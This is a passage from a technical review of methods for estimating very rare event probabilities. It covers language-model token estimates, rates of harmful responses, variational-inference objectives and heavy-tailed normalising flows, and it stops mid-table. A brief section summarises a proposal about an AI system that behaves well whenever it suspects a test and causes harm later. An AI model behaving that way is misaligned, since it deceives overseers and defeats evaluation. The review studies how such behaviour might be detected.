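- *Gradient importance sampling* makes input tokens more common if they tend to raise the target's score. It treats each position in the input separately, so it can miss a token that comes out on top only when, for example, the last two input tokens match.
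- *Random-walk importance sampling* uses MCMC to change one input token at a time, favouring inputs that give the target a high score. It can find such combinations.
- *Recombination* works on the model's *activations*, the internal numbers from which it calculates the scores. It splits each of the 65,536 recorded activation vectors into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors. It then finds the share that would produce the target. This is accurate only if the two parts are independent.
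- A *normal fit* approximates the gap between the target's score and the highest score with a normal distribution.

Both kinds of importance sampling beat recombination, and the normal fit was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. On the four-layer model, random-walk importance sampling had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.62 for the best single estimate for all tokens. Underestimating every probability by a factor of about 4, or overestimating it by a factor of about 11, would also give a loss of 1.48.

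These scores overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The loss depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so it is infinite when the estimate is zero, as it often was. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve that replaced zeros with a small positive number. They fitted the curve to the true probabilities of the other tokens, which a user would not know.

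### A loss that allows zeros, and splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without the fitted curve. Their loss for an estimate p of a true probability q is

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio p/q, and an optional extra factor gives more weight to the rarest events. The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes them equally, so an error by a factor of ten in either direction gives a loss of about 3. At α = 2 the loss is nearly the same as Wu and Hilton's. Underestimating by a factor of ten then gives a loss of 6.7, while overestimating by the same factor gives 1.4. For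 a factor of a thousand, the losses are about 990 and 5.9.

They also proposed a method that applies splitting to the activations of the model's last layer. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to 65,536 recorded activation vectors, after rescaling them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The method ranks vectors by how far the target token's score falls below the highest score of any other token, and the event occurs when this gap reaches zero. At each level, the method keeps the 40% of its 2,000 vectors with the smallest gaps, copies them to get back to 2,000, and moves the copies with 900 steps of a corrected Langevin algorithm. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

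The table shows the average losses over the eight input distributions. Lower is better.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient importance sampling | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Recombination | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
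| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

When both kinds of error carry the same penalty, splitting does best, though only narrowly on the two-layer model. When underestimates carry a larger penalty, recombination does best, because it tends to overestimate and so avoids the largest penalties. Importance sampling came first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but comes last here, mainly because its estimates of zero now count. At α = 2, the penalty for estimating zero for a one-in-ten-million event is about 300,000. That figure depends on the choice of ε, so the size of the gap between importance sampling and the other methods means little.

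These averages are all poor in absolute terms. Guessing 10⁻⁷ for every token, without running the model, would be off by at most a factor of 100 and would lose at most about 16 per token at α = 1.5, which is better than every average in the left half of the table. The guess exploits the known range of the test, but the comparison shows that the averages are high because of a minority of very large errors.

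When Parulekar and Liu ran the splitting method five times on the same token, the estimates typically differed by about 25% or less. Across tokens, however, the errors varied by factors of between about 5 and 1,000. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

The more likely cause is the fitted distribution. Splitting estimates the probability of the event under that distribution, and more computing cannot correct a poor fit. For the hexadecimal inputs, Parulekar and Liu found that a normal distribution gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 92% of a small sample of tokens. They also tried Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails when they have fewer degrees of freedom. The share fell to 50% with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with five and zero with three. For the two other kinds of input they checked, the choice of distribution made little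 difference.

The reference values are also uncertain. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² runs, which gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, recombination matched or beat splitting in some comparisons at α = 1.5, especially on the two-layer model. Splitting still did better when the loss gave extra weight to the rarest events, but splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long as recombination for each token.

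### Rare harmful responses

In ordinary use, a language model chooses each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability that a given question gets a harmful answer. They note that if this probability is one in a million, a million queries a day will produce about one harmful answer a day.

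Researchers put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models and used another model to judge the responses. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response. After 10,000 random responses to each request, it had given at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the model with the lowest rates, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

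To avoid sampling 10,000 responses each time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model to give harmful responses more often, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They tuned the strength of the alteration on a tenth of the requests, because a stronger alteration produces more harmful responses but also more extreme weights.

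With 1,000 responses per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from counting events in 10,000 responses. Estimating Small Tail Probabilities with Approximate Bayesian Inference reports that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses across its experiments, and that it can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 responses. The method was also used to estimate how often two models flattered users or invented facts.

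These tests do not cover the far tail. An event with probability 10⁻⁴ has a 37% chance of never occurring in 10,000 responses, and the comparison left out requests for which counting gave zero. Some of the estimates were as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², too small to check by counting. Judge errors also matter at these values. If the judge wrongly labels one harmless response in 100,000 as harmful, the estimate cannot fall much below 10⁻⁵, however good the sampling is.

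Angell and colleagues also had another model rephrase each request 25 times, and these small changes in wording often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. The estimate for one request was zero, but for a rephrased version it was 0.14. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave in use. The researchers instead used the estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the highest probability among new requests, and the predictions were close to the results for the remaining 70%. This method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

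### Estimating from a model's internals

Importance sampling must produce an event to estimate the event's probability, and this may be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives that code a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

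The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the same group as Wu and Hilton's study, argues for estimation methods that don't need to find such inputs. It focuses mainly on an AI system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and does harm later. Testers might never find an input that exposes it. But such a system would probably misjudge its situation occasionally, so it would be much more likely to cause harm than a harmless system, even if both probabilities were tiny. A rough estimate could then be enough to tell them apart. Developers could also train a system to lower its estimated probability of harmful behaviour.

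The proposed method starts with a distribution over inputs and approximates the distribution of each layer's activations from that of the layer before. It then estimates the probability of catastrophe from the last layer's distribution. One version approximates the activations in each layer with a normal distribution that matches their mean and covariance. Another models the activations as sums of independent features.

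An example in the proposal shows both the appeal and the weakness of this approach. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 features of an action are large at the same time, and each is large with probability 1/100. If the features are independent, the probability of a report is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. If they always occur together, it is 1/100. The estimate depends almost entirely on how the features are assumed to be related, and there are no samples that could test that assumption.

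The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in the same document that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. It also noted that choosing each layer's distribution by minimising KL divergence may ignore features that matter only for catastrophes. KL is an average over typical inputs, so these features have almost no effect on it. The group described finding a better measure as one of the major open questions. The method also needs a reliable detector of catastrophes, which the group did not yet know how to build.

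The experiments support some of these doubts. Wu and Hilton tested recombination, an early attempt at the approach, and found that adding samples stopped improving its accuracy while it was still less accurate than importance sampling. They attributed this to the method's assumption of independence. Parulekar and Liu add that activations in language models have heavy tails and a few extreme coordinates, so removing correlations does not make them independent. They note that a method working on activations may also count vectors that no real input can produce.

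Parulekar and Liu report that Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated the outputs of wide networks with random weights, including some low probabilities, more efficiently than sampling does. The networks were untrained and had normally distributed inputs, so their activations are much easier to describe than a trained language model's.

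## Choosing the objective for a variational fit

Importance sampling and splitting can miss a rare event because none of their draws reaches it. A variational fit is a simple distribution whose tail probabilities usually follow from a formula, however small they are. It can still have the same problem, because the fitting algorithm learns about the posterior from random draws, and in most methods those draws come from the fit itself. The *objective*, the quantity that the algorithm minimises, determines how strongly it penalises a fit for covering part of the posterior badly.

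### How a reverse KL fit loses a region

Let θ stand for the unknowns and Q for the fitted distribution. The evidence, which normalises the posterior density, is usually too hard to compute. The algorithm therefore leaves it out and gives each draw θ from Q a weight:

w(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) / Q(θ)

The average of log w is called the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), and it satisfies

average over Q of log w = log evidence − reverse KL

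The evidence does not depend on Q, so raising the ELBO lowers reverse KL by the same amount. For a normal fit, the algorithm writes each draw as μ + σZ, where Z is standard normal. It calculates how log w would change if μ and σ changed slightly, averages the result over a few draws, adjusts μ and σ, and repeats.

If Q puts almost no mass in a region, no draws land there, so the posterior mass in that region does not affect the adjustments to Q. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) describes reverse KL as insensitive to regions of high posterior density that Q fails to cover.

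More draws would not solve this. If a fit omits a region with posterior probability m and is otherwise perfect, its exact reverse KL is only −log(1 − m), which is 0.69 when the region is half of the posterior and 10⁻⁶ when its probability is one in a million. Huggins and colleagues note that the reverse KL of a variational fit can easily lie anywhere from 1 to nearly 500, so nobody would notice a difference of 10⁻⁶.

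### The mass-covering alternatives

Several other objectives penalise omissions more heavily. *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence* (Wang, Liu and Liu, 2018) gives a common formula for their gradients. Each gradient is a weighted average, over draws from Q, of how log w changes when a small adjustment to the fit's parameters moves the draw. The objectives differ only in the weights they give the draws.

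| Objective | Quantity minimised | How much a draw counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | average over Q of log(Q/P) | 1 |
| Forward KL | average over P of log(P/Q) | w |
| Chi-squared upper bound | ½ log(average over Q of w²) | w² |
| Alpha-divergence | (average over Q of (P/Q)^α − 1) / (α(α − 1)) | w^α |
| Tail-adaptive f-divergence | no fixed formula | n divided by the rank of w among n draws |

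*Forward KL* is an average over the posterior, which the user cannot sample directly. The usual remedy is to sample from Q instead and weight the samples, dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights. An older method, expectation propagation, minimises forward KL separately for small pieces of the model, but it may not converge.

*Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization* (Dieng, Tran and colleagues, 2016) introduces the *chi-squared upper bound* (CUBO). It equals log evidence + ½ log(1 + χ²), so it is never below the log evidence, and minimising it minimises the chi-squared divergence. The logarithm of a sample average is biased low, so an estimate of the CUBO can fall below the log evidence. Dieng and colleagues therefore minimise the average squared importance weight, w², which can be estimated from draws without bias. On four classification problems, their method had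 slightly lower test error than reverse KL, but the differences were smaller than the reported spread, and classification error is weak evidence of how well a method fits the tails.

*Alpha-divergences* include the others as special cases. They approach reverse KL as α falls to 0 and forward KL as α approaches 1, and α = 2 gives half the chi-squared divergence. A larger α penalises the fit more for missing posterior mass, but alpha-divergences, like Rényi divergences, can be infinite if the fit is too narrow. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the chi-squared divergence is infinite when the fit has half the posterior's variance or less.

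The *tail-adaptive f-divergence* replaces each weight with a number based on its rank. With 200 draws, the draw with the largest weight supplies 17% of the new total, whether its original weight is slightly larger than the next or a million times larger. This keeps the gradient stable, but the divergence changes with the draws and the algorithm never computes it, so users cannot use its value to bound a tail probability.

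### Covering more mass does not ensure an overestimate

If a small region has posterior probability m and the fit gives it probability xm, while staying proportional to the posterior inside the region and outside it, the penalty is very nearly m(x log x − x + 1) for reverse KL, m(x − 1 − log x) for forward KL and m(x + 1/x − 2) for chi-squared. The table gives these penalties as multiples of m.

| Objective | Region omitted | Probability 10 times too small | Probability 10 times too large |
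|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.67 | 14 |
| Forward KL | infinite | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Chi-squared | infinite | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Forward KL prevents the fit from omitting the tail entirely, but it penalises a tenfold overestimate almost five times as much as a tenfold underestimate. An underestimate would have to reach a factor of about 2,200 to be penalised as much as a tenfold overestimate. Chi-squared divergence penalises the two errors equally, and only alpha-divergences with α above 2 penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

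Xu, He and Moka (2026), in *Beyond Global Divergences*, proved a related result about small neighbourhoods of a point. Reverse KL can shrink to zero along a sequence of approximations while each approximation's probability for the neighbourhood falls at the wrong rate as the neighbourhood shrinks. The approximate and exact probabilities stay within a constant factor of each other if a local version of the divergence, divided by the neighbourhood's own probability, stays below 1. This threshold equals the penalty for omission under reverse KL in the table. To show that a reverse KL fit has not dropped a one-in-a-million region, a user would have to show the total divergence is below 10⁻⁶.

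A restricted family makes the problem worse, because changing the fit in one region also changes it in others. The next table shows the best normal fit under each objective, calculated exactly, for the earlier posterior with 0.9999 of its mass in N(0, 1) and 0.0001 in a distant lump, N(10, 1).

| | Mean | Variance | Exceeds 2 | Exceeds 6 | Exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.023 | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
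| Reverse KL fit | 0 | 1 | 0.023 | 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Forward KL fit | 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.023 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ |
| Chi-squared fit | 0.24 | 3.7 | 0.18 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The best normal fit under forward KL always has the posterior's mean and variance. The lump hardly changes either of these, so forward KL does no better than reverse KL here. The chi-squared fit overestimates the probability of exceeding 6 by a factor of 14 and underestimates the probability of exceeding 10 by a factor of about 230. It also overestimates the probability of exceeding 2, an ordinary event, by a factor of eight.

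A sampling algorithm would probably not find this chi-squared fit. The lump keeps the fitted variance at 3.7 mainly through values around 11.5, which are 5.8 standard deviations from the fit's mean. Only about three in a billion draws from the fit land beyond that point. With a few hundred draws per step, the gradient would almost always reflect only the main peak, and the fit would shrink towards N(0, 1).

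Forward KL does help in mean-field fits, which treat the unknowns as independent. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that, for normal posteriors with correlated unknowns, forward KL gives each unknown its correct variance, reverse KL gives at least one unknown too small a variance, and alpha-divergences with α between 0 and 1 give variances in between. If two unknowns have a correlation of 0.9, reverse KL gives each of them 19% of its true variance. A value that one unknown exceeds with probability 10⁻⁶ then gets a probability below 10⁻²⁷, while the forward KL fit gives exactly 10⁻⁶. This leaves no safety margin, and forward KL still underestimates the tail probability for a sum of positively correlated unknowns.

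Forward KL can also produce a fit that is too narrow for importance sampling. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives the example of a standard normal variable exceeding 4. If the sampling distribution is a normal with variance 1, forward KL puts its mean at 4.23. If the variance is fitted too, forward KL sets it to 0.047, the variance of the values above 4. The sampling density then falls much faster than the original density far above 4, so the importance weights have infinite variance.

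### An upper limit from an estimated divergence

A chi-squared value would turn a fit into an upper limit on the probability of an event A, because P(A) is at most Q(A) + √(χ² Q(A)). The user does not know χ², but the gap between the CUBO and the ELBO limits it:

χ² ≤ exp(2 × (CUBO − ELBO)) − 1

If Q(A) is 10⁻⁶, showing that the true probability is at most 10⁻⁵ would require a gap of about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

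The limit holds only for the exact CUBO. An estimate that averages w² over draws from Q can be far too low. With the distant lump, for example, 1,000 draws would almost certainly give an estimated gap of zero.

The same can happen when the posterior has a single peak. Let the posterior be N(0, 1) and the fit N(0, 0.4), and let A be the event that the quantity exceeds 4.75. The true probability is 10⁻⁶, and the fit gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The chi-squared divergence is infinite, so it gives no finite upper limit. But any finite set of draws gives a finite average, and with 1,000 draws the average of w², with the evidence scaled to 1, is typically around 2. The calculated upper limit on P(A) is then about 2 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the true value. The calculated limit is too low in about 98% of runs. The error is worst when the fit is too narrow, which is when the user most needs the limit.

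### More unknowns make these objectives harder to minimise

*Tightening Bounds for Variational Inference by Revisiting Perturbation Theory* (Bamler, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains the difficulty by noting that log w grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model. Reverse KL depends on log w, so its noise grows moderately, while alpha-divergences depend on a power of w, so their noise grows exponentially. As a compromise, Bamler and colleagues propose bounds that use a polynomial in log w. In their tests, these bounds underestimated posterior variances less than reverse KL and had less noisy gradients than alpha-divergences.

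In *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, Geffner and Domke (2020) analyzed the *signal-to-noise ratio* of the gradient, which is the squared size of the average gradient divided by the average squared size of its estimates. They proved that, when the unknowns are independent in both the posterior and the fit, the ratio for reverse KL does not depend on the number of unknowns, while for every other alpha-divergence, each extra unknown that the fit gets wrong multiplies the ratio by a number below 1.

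Their experiment used an easy target, a standard normal distribution in 8, 32 or 128 dimensions. The fit started with the right mean and shape but with standard deviations of 2 instead of 1. Reverse KL converged in about 30 steps in every case. With α = 1.5 and 32 dimensions, 1,000 steps made no meaningful progress even with 10,000 draws per step. With 128 dimensions, the optimization failed for every α above 0 that they tried. By their formula, the signal-to-noise ratio for forward KL at the starting point is multiplied by 0.66 for each extra dimension, so going from 1 to 128 dimensions divides it by about 10²³.

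Some methods are biased but less noisy. Geffner and Domke report that in high dimensions these methods often minimise reverse KL whatever α the user chose, and return fits that are far too narrow. This could happen even when the user chose α to get a mass-covering fit.

Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, explain why sampling-based estimates of divergences such as forward KL and chi-squared tend to be too low. When the importance weights are heavy-tailed, most of their average comes from rare, very large values, so a typical sample average lies below the true one. They measure how heavy the tail is with a number k. For a normal posterior with one unknown and a narrower normal fit, k is the share of the posterior variance that the fit misses. They consider estimates of an alpha-divergence unreliable when k times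 the larger of α and 1 exceeds 0.7. In this case, the fit needs at least 30% of the posterior's variance for forward KL and at least 65% for chi-squared. With more unknowns, the mismatches combine and the estimated k rises.

Dhaka and colleagues tested the objectives on a regression with 2 to 50 coefficients and errors from a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. Reverse KL used 10 draws per step, while the mass-covering objectives used 200 and started from the reverse KL solution. The chi-squared divergence failed to converge at about 10 coefficients, so they dropped it. Forward KL and the tail-adaptive divergence gave less accurate covariances than reverse KL, especially with *normalising flows*, flexible families that transform a simple distribution through a series of invertible functions. For most step sizes, forward KL with flows converged only when there were two coefficients.

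The far tail of this posterior is light, although Dhaka and colleagues describe the posterior as heavy-tailed. The coefficients have normal priors and the likelihood is bounded, so the posterior density is at most a constant times a normal density. The experiment shows how hard the optimisation is, but it does not test a posterior whose tail decays as a power law. Dhaka and colleagues also measured accuracy using means, covariances and predictions, not tail probabilities.

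### Newer methods

The main difficulty is that draws from Q rarely reach the regions that Q covers badly. *Flow Annealed Importance Sampling Bootstrap* (2022) addresses this by moving the draws before using them to fit a normalising flow. It minimises the alpha-divergence with α = 2, for which the ideal draws come from a distribution proportional to P²/Q. MCMC steps move each draw from Q through a series of intermediate distributions towards the ideal one. According to *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching* (2025), the algorithm then maximises the average of log Q over the moved draws, with weights that correct for the draws not exactly following the ideal distribution.

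This helps only if the MCMC steps can move draws from the fit to the parts of the posterior it misses. In the example with the distant lump, a fit of N(0, 1) is almost exactly proportional to the posterior up to about 5.9, so all the intermediate distributions are nearly the same there. Nothing pushes a draw towards the lump until it passes 5.9, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ under the fit.

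Bounded divergences are easier to optimise because they cannot become infinite. The 2026 work on amortised inference mentioned above uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is bounded and compares both P and Q with a mixture of the two. In its balanced form, omitting a region of probability m adds only about 0.35m to the divergence, a sixth of what making the region ten times too probable adds. The bound therefore keeps the optimisation stable but leaves only a small penalty for omitting rare regions.

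Recent work still describes the older difficulties as unsolved. *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference* (2025) notes that the most practical methods for alpha-type objectives other than the two KL limits use biased gradients. *Bures-Wasserstein Importance-Weighted Evidence Lower Bound* (2026) states that minimising forward KL directly is computationally hard and can be unstable. Its method instead averages several importance weights before taking the logarithm, which encourages the fit to cover more mass while staying close to the reverse KL approach.

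In *Variational inference via radial transport*, Ghafourpour, Chewi and colleagues (2026) kept reverse KL but changed the approximating family. Their method, radVI, starts from a normal fit and adjusts how quickly the density falls with distance from the centre. They tested it on Neal's funnel, a standard hard case in which one unknown, z, is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and every other unknown is normal with mean 0 and variance e^z. With 25 other unknowns, they estimated the probability that |z| exceeds 2. The true value is 0.317, while the normal fit gave 0 and radVI gave 0.214.

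Ghafourpour and colleagues computed these estimates by importance sampling from each fit, rather than reading the probability off the fitted distribution. They used 2,000 draws and averaged the results over 1,000 trials. Weighting could not help the normal fit, because the event apparently never occurred in its draws. The normal distribution that minimises reverse KL for this funnel gives z a variance of 4/51, or a standard deviation of 0.28. A value of 2 is therefore more than seven standard deviations from the centre, and the event has a probability of about 10⁻¹² under the fit.

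This event is one standard deviation out in the true distribution and has probability 0.317. If reverse KL can badly underestimate the probability of such a common event, a user has little reason to trust it for an event with probability one in a million. The exact forward KL fit would have matched z's variance of 4 and given the correct probability. But an algorithm that started from the narrow reverse KL fit and used weighted draws would have had almost no draws far enough out to reveal that larger variance.

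### When a mass-covering fit is worth its cost

A mass-covering objective is most useful when there are few unknowns and the user will correct the fit by importance sampling. A fit wider than the posterior keeps the weights small, whereas a narrower one can produce rare, enormous weights. Dhaka and colleagues recommend mass-covering objectives only for easy posteriors with few unknowns, and reverse KL otherwise. For higher dimensions, they suggest combining reverse KL with a flow and importance weighting.

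Their predictions for six real data sets, with 5 to 90 unknowns, only partly support this advice. Importance weighting improved the forward KL fits on all five data sets where the scores were finite, but the reverse KL fits on only two of six. Even after weighting, forward KL scored better than reverse KL on only one data set, the smallest, with five unknowns. Weighting raised its log predictive score there from −110 to −70.5, compared with −71.7 for reverse KL and −71.1 for a long MCMC run.

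Starting the optimisation from a wide distribution is safer than starting from the reverse KL solution, because a narrow start can produce too few draws in the tails for weighting to correct the fit. Even a wide start doesn't justify treating the fitted Q(A) as a conservative estimate of P(A). That requires evidence about A itself, such as draws that reach it by every plausible route or a proven bound on the density ratio throughout A.

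## Choosing a variational family with heavy enough tails

The objective determines which member of the variational family the algorithm looks for, but the algorithm can't produce a tail that no member of the family has. Suppose the posterior of an unknown is a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has mean 0 and variance 3. The best normal fit under forward KL has the same mean and variance.

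| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it, Student's t | Normal with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.0077 | 0.0019 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻³¹ |

The normal fit overestimates the tail probability at a threshold of 3, so a check there would suggest that the fit is conservative. At a threshold of 10, its estimate is too low by a factor of about 270,000. The true probability falls roughly as the inverse cube of the threshold, so doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 reduces it only by a factor of about eight.

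A quantity X is *heavy-tailed* if the average of e^(λ|X|) is infinite for every positive λ, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, and its tail probability falls like x^(−ν). Even mildly heavy tails matter for rare events. With 10 degrees of freedom, a t-distributed quantity exceeds 9.75 with probability one in a million, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. With 30 degrees of freedom, the two curves look almost identical, yet the normal still underestimates the one-in-a-million probability by a factor of 140.

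### Why stretching a normal distribution is not enough

Normalising flows draw z from a base distribution, usually a standard normal, and apply an invertible function T to it. The density of x = T(z) is the base density at z divided by the factor by which T stretches volume near z, so the algorithm can compute it exactly. Flows can turn a normal distribution into very complicated shapes, but most cannot give it heavy tails.

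The obstacle is a limit on steepness. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if |T(a) − T(b)| is at most L|a − b| for all a and b. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a Lipschitz function of a light-tailed quantity is light-tailed. The proof takes four steps:

1. If Z is light-tailed, the average of e^(λ₁|Z|) is finite for some positive λ₁.
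2. Because T is Lipschitz, |T(z)| ≤ |T(0)| + L|z|.
3. The average of e^(λ|T(Z)|) is therefore at most e^(λ|T(0)|) times the average of e^(λL|Z|).
4. With λ = λ₁/L the right-hand side is finite, so T(Z) is light-tailed.

For a normal base there is also a numerical limit. Let f(Z) be any single output of the flow, with median m. Then

P(f(Z) > m + t) ≤ Φ(−t/L)

for any number of unknowns. At least half of the base distribution's mass lies where f is at most m, and a point where f exceeds m + t must be more than t/L away from all of that region. By a classical result, the normal mass further than t/L from a region holding half the total is greatest when the region is a half-space, and it is then Φ(−t/L). Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2022), in *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows*, use a similar argument to show that a Lipschitz flow with a normal base has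 tails no heavier than some normal distribution's.

These results apply to many popular flows. Real-NVP, MAF and Glow multiply each coordinate by a factor and add a shift, both of which neural networks calculate from other coordinates. Some of these designs allow an exponential factor, which could produce heavy tails, but Jaini and colleagues found that this made training unstable, and implementations usually cap the factor instead. Liang and colleagues say that a capped factor and a Lipschitz shift are sufficient to make a flow Lipschitz. This is not strictly true, because if the factor for one coordinate depends on a second, the slope with respect to the second grows with the first. The tails are still light, because the proof only requires |T(z)| to grow no faster than a multiple of |z|. Neural spline flows are Lipschitz by design and leave values outside a fixed window unchanged. Liang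 and colleagues noted in 2022 that the flow tools in Pyro and PyMC and the variational method in Stan all used a normal base by default.

Jaini and colleagues trained Real-NVP on 10,000 draws from a two-dimensional Student's t with 2 degrees of freedom. They measured tail weight with a coefficient γ, where the level exceeded with probability p grows like p^(−γ) as p approaches 0. They estimated γ as 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for both the normal base and the fitted flow, whether the flow had two, three or five blocks. The exact values are 0.5 for the target and 0 for the base, so the estimates are useful only for comparison.

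### When a steep map is enough

A user who cares about only one threshold may not need the shape of the tail beyond it to be right. A Lipschitz map can match the true probability of exceeding that threshold if L is large enough, and the bound above gives the smallest such L. The table applies the bound to the Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom. The last column gives the slope, at the same point, of the increasing function that maps a standard normal exactly to this distribution.

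| Probability | Threshold | Smallest possible L | Slope of the exact map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10.2 | 3.3 | 12 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 103 | 22 | 170 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,033 | 172 | 2,100 |

The objection holds for the first row. A slope of 12 is not extreme, and a run with 100,000 draws includes about 100 beyond the threshold. The algorithm can therefore learn the shape of the map there.

It is much weaker for the other rows. The exact map has a slope of 1.1 at the centre and 170 at z = 4.75, so the flow has to bend sharply in a region that its draws rarely reach. The variational runs in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (Hickling and Prangle, 2024) take 10,000 steps with 100 draws each, so a run includes about one draw beyond 4.75 in any given coordinate. The fitted slope there therefore depends mostly on how the architecture extrapolates.

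Good agreement within the sampled range is also weak evidence about the tail beyond it. Jaini and colleagues found that flows built from polynomials had an estimated γ of 0.81 over 10,000 draws, the same as the target's. But Liang and colleagues proved that no polynomial can turn a normal distribution into one with a power-law tail, so the match must fail somewhere beyond the range of those draws.

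### Starting from a heavy-tailed distribution

One remedy is to replace the normal base with a Student's t. Jaini and colleagues call the result a *tail-adaptive flow* and train the degrees of freedom along with the other parameters. In their experiment the estimated γ rose from 0.15 to 0.80, close to the target's 0.81.

The degrees of freedom have to be right, because the flow T cannot correct them if both T and its inverse are Lipschitz. Far from the centre, |T(z)| then stays between fixed multiples of |z|, so the output's tail decays with the same power as the base's. Using the same degrees of freedom for every coordinate also gives every unknown a heavy tail. If an unknown is really N(0, 1) and the fit is a Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance, the estimated probability of exceeding 4.75 is 1.9 × 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁶. Laszkiewicz, Lederer and Fischer (2022), in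 *Marginal Tail-Adaptive Normalizing Flows*, proved under mild conditions that if every base coordinate is heavy-tailed, flows that scale and shift each coordinate produce only heavy-tailed output coordinates.

Liang and colleagues therefore give each coordinate its own degrees of freedom. Laszkiewicz and colleagues, who fit flows to data, first estimate each coordinate's tail weight and use a normal base for the light-tailed ones. They put the light-tailed coordinates first so that none of them depends on a heavy-tailed one. Both methods address the tail of each unknown separately, but not how often several unknowns are extreme together.

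Liang and colleagues report modest gains. In a regression on the prices of 5,000 diamonds, the estimated log evidence was 2,970 with a normal base, 2,974 with shared degrees of freedom and 2,977 with separate ones, compared with a reference value of 3,725 from MCMC. For the eight-schools problem, the corresponding estimates were −53.3, −52.5 and −51.0, with standard errors of at least 3, compared with a reference value of −47.8. These scores mostly reflect the bulk of the distribution, and none of the experiments measured a tail probability.

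A heavy-tailed base also makes training harder, because its extreme values go straight into the neural networks. Hickling and Prangle showed this with a regression in which the output was one of the inputs plus N(0, 1) noise, so the best possible mean squared error was 1. With 100 inputs from a Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom, small networks had median errors of 1.02 and 1.15, depending on the activation function. With 1 degree of freedom, the median errors were about 100,000 and 336.

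### Adding the heavy tail in the last step

Hickling and Prangle keep the normal base and a standard flow, and add a final layer that is not Lipschitz. In the upper tail, the layer turns z into

x = μ + (σ/λ) [p(z)^(−λ) − 1]

where p(z) is the probability that a standard normal value lies further from zero than z. The lower tail has its own λ. As z grows, p(z) shrinks extremely fast, so x grows fast enough to produce a power-law tail. If z is exactly standard normal, the probability of exceeding x is

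½ [1 + λ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/λ)

so λ = 1/3 gives the same power as a Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom. The neural networks only ever receive moderate values.

They compared this layer with a heavy-tailed base in variational inference. The target had independent Student's t unknowns and one more unknown equal to one of these plus normal noise. For 50 unknowns, the table shows the effective sample size after importance weighting as a fraction of the number of draws, so a perfect fit scores 1.

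| Method | 1 degree of freedom | 2 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
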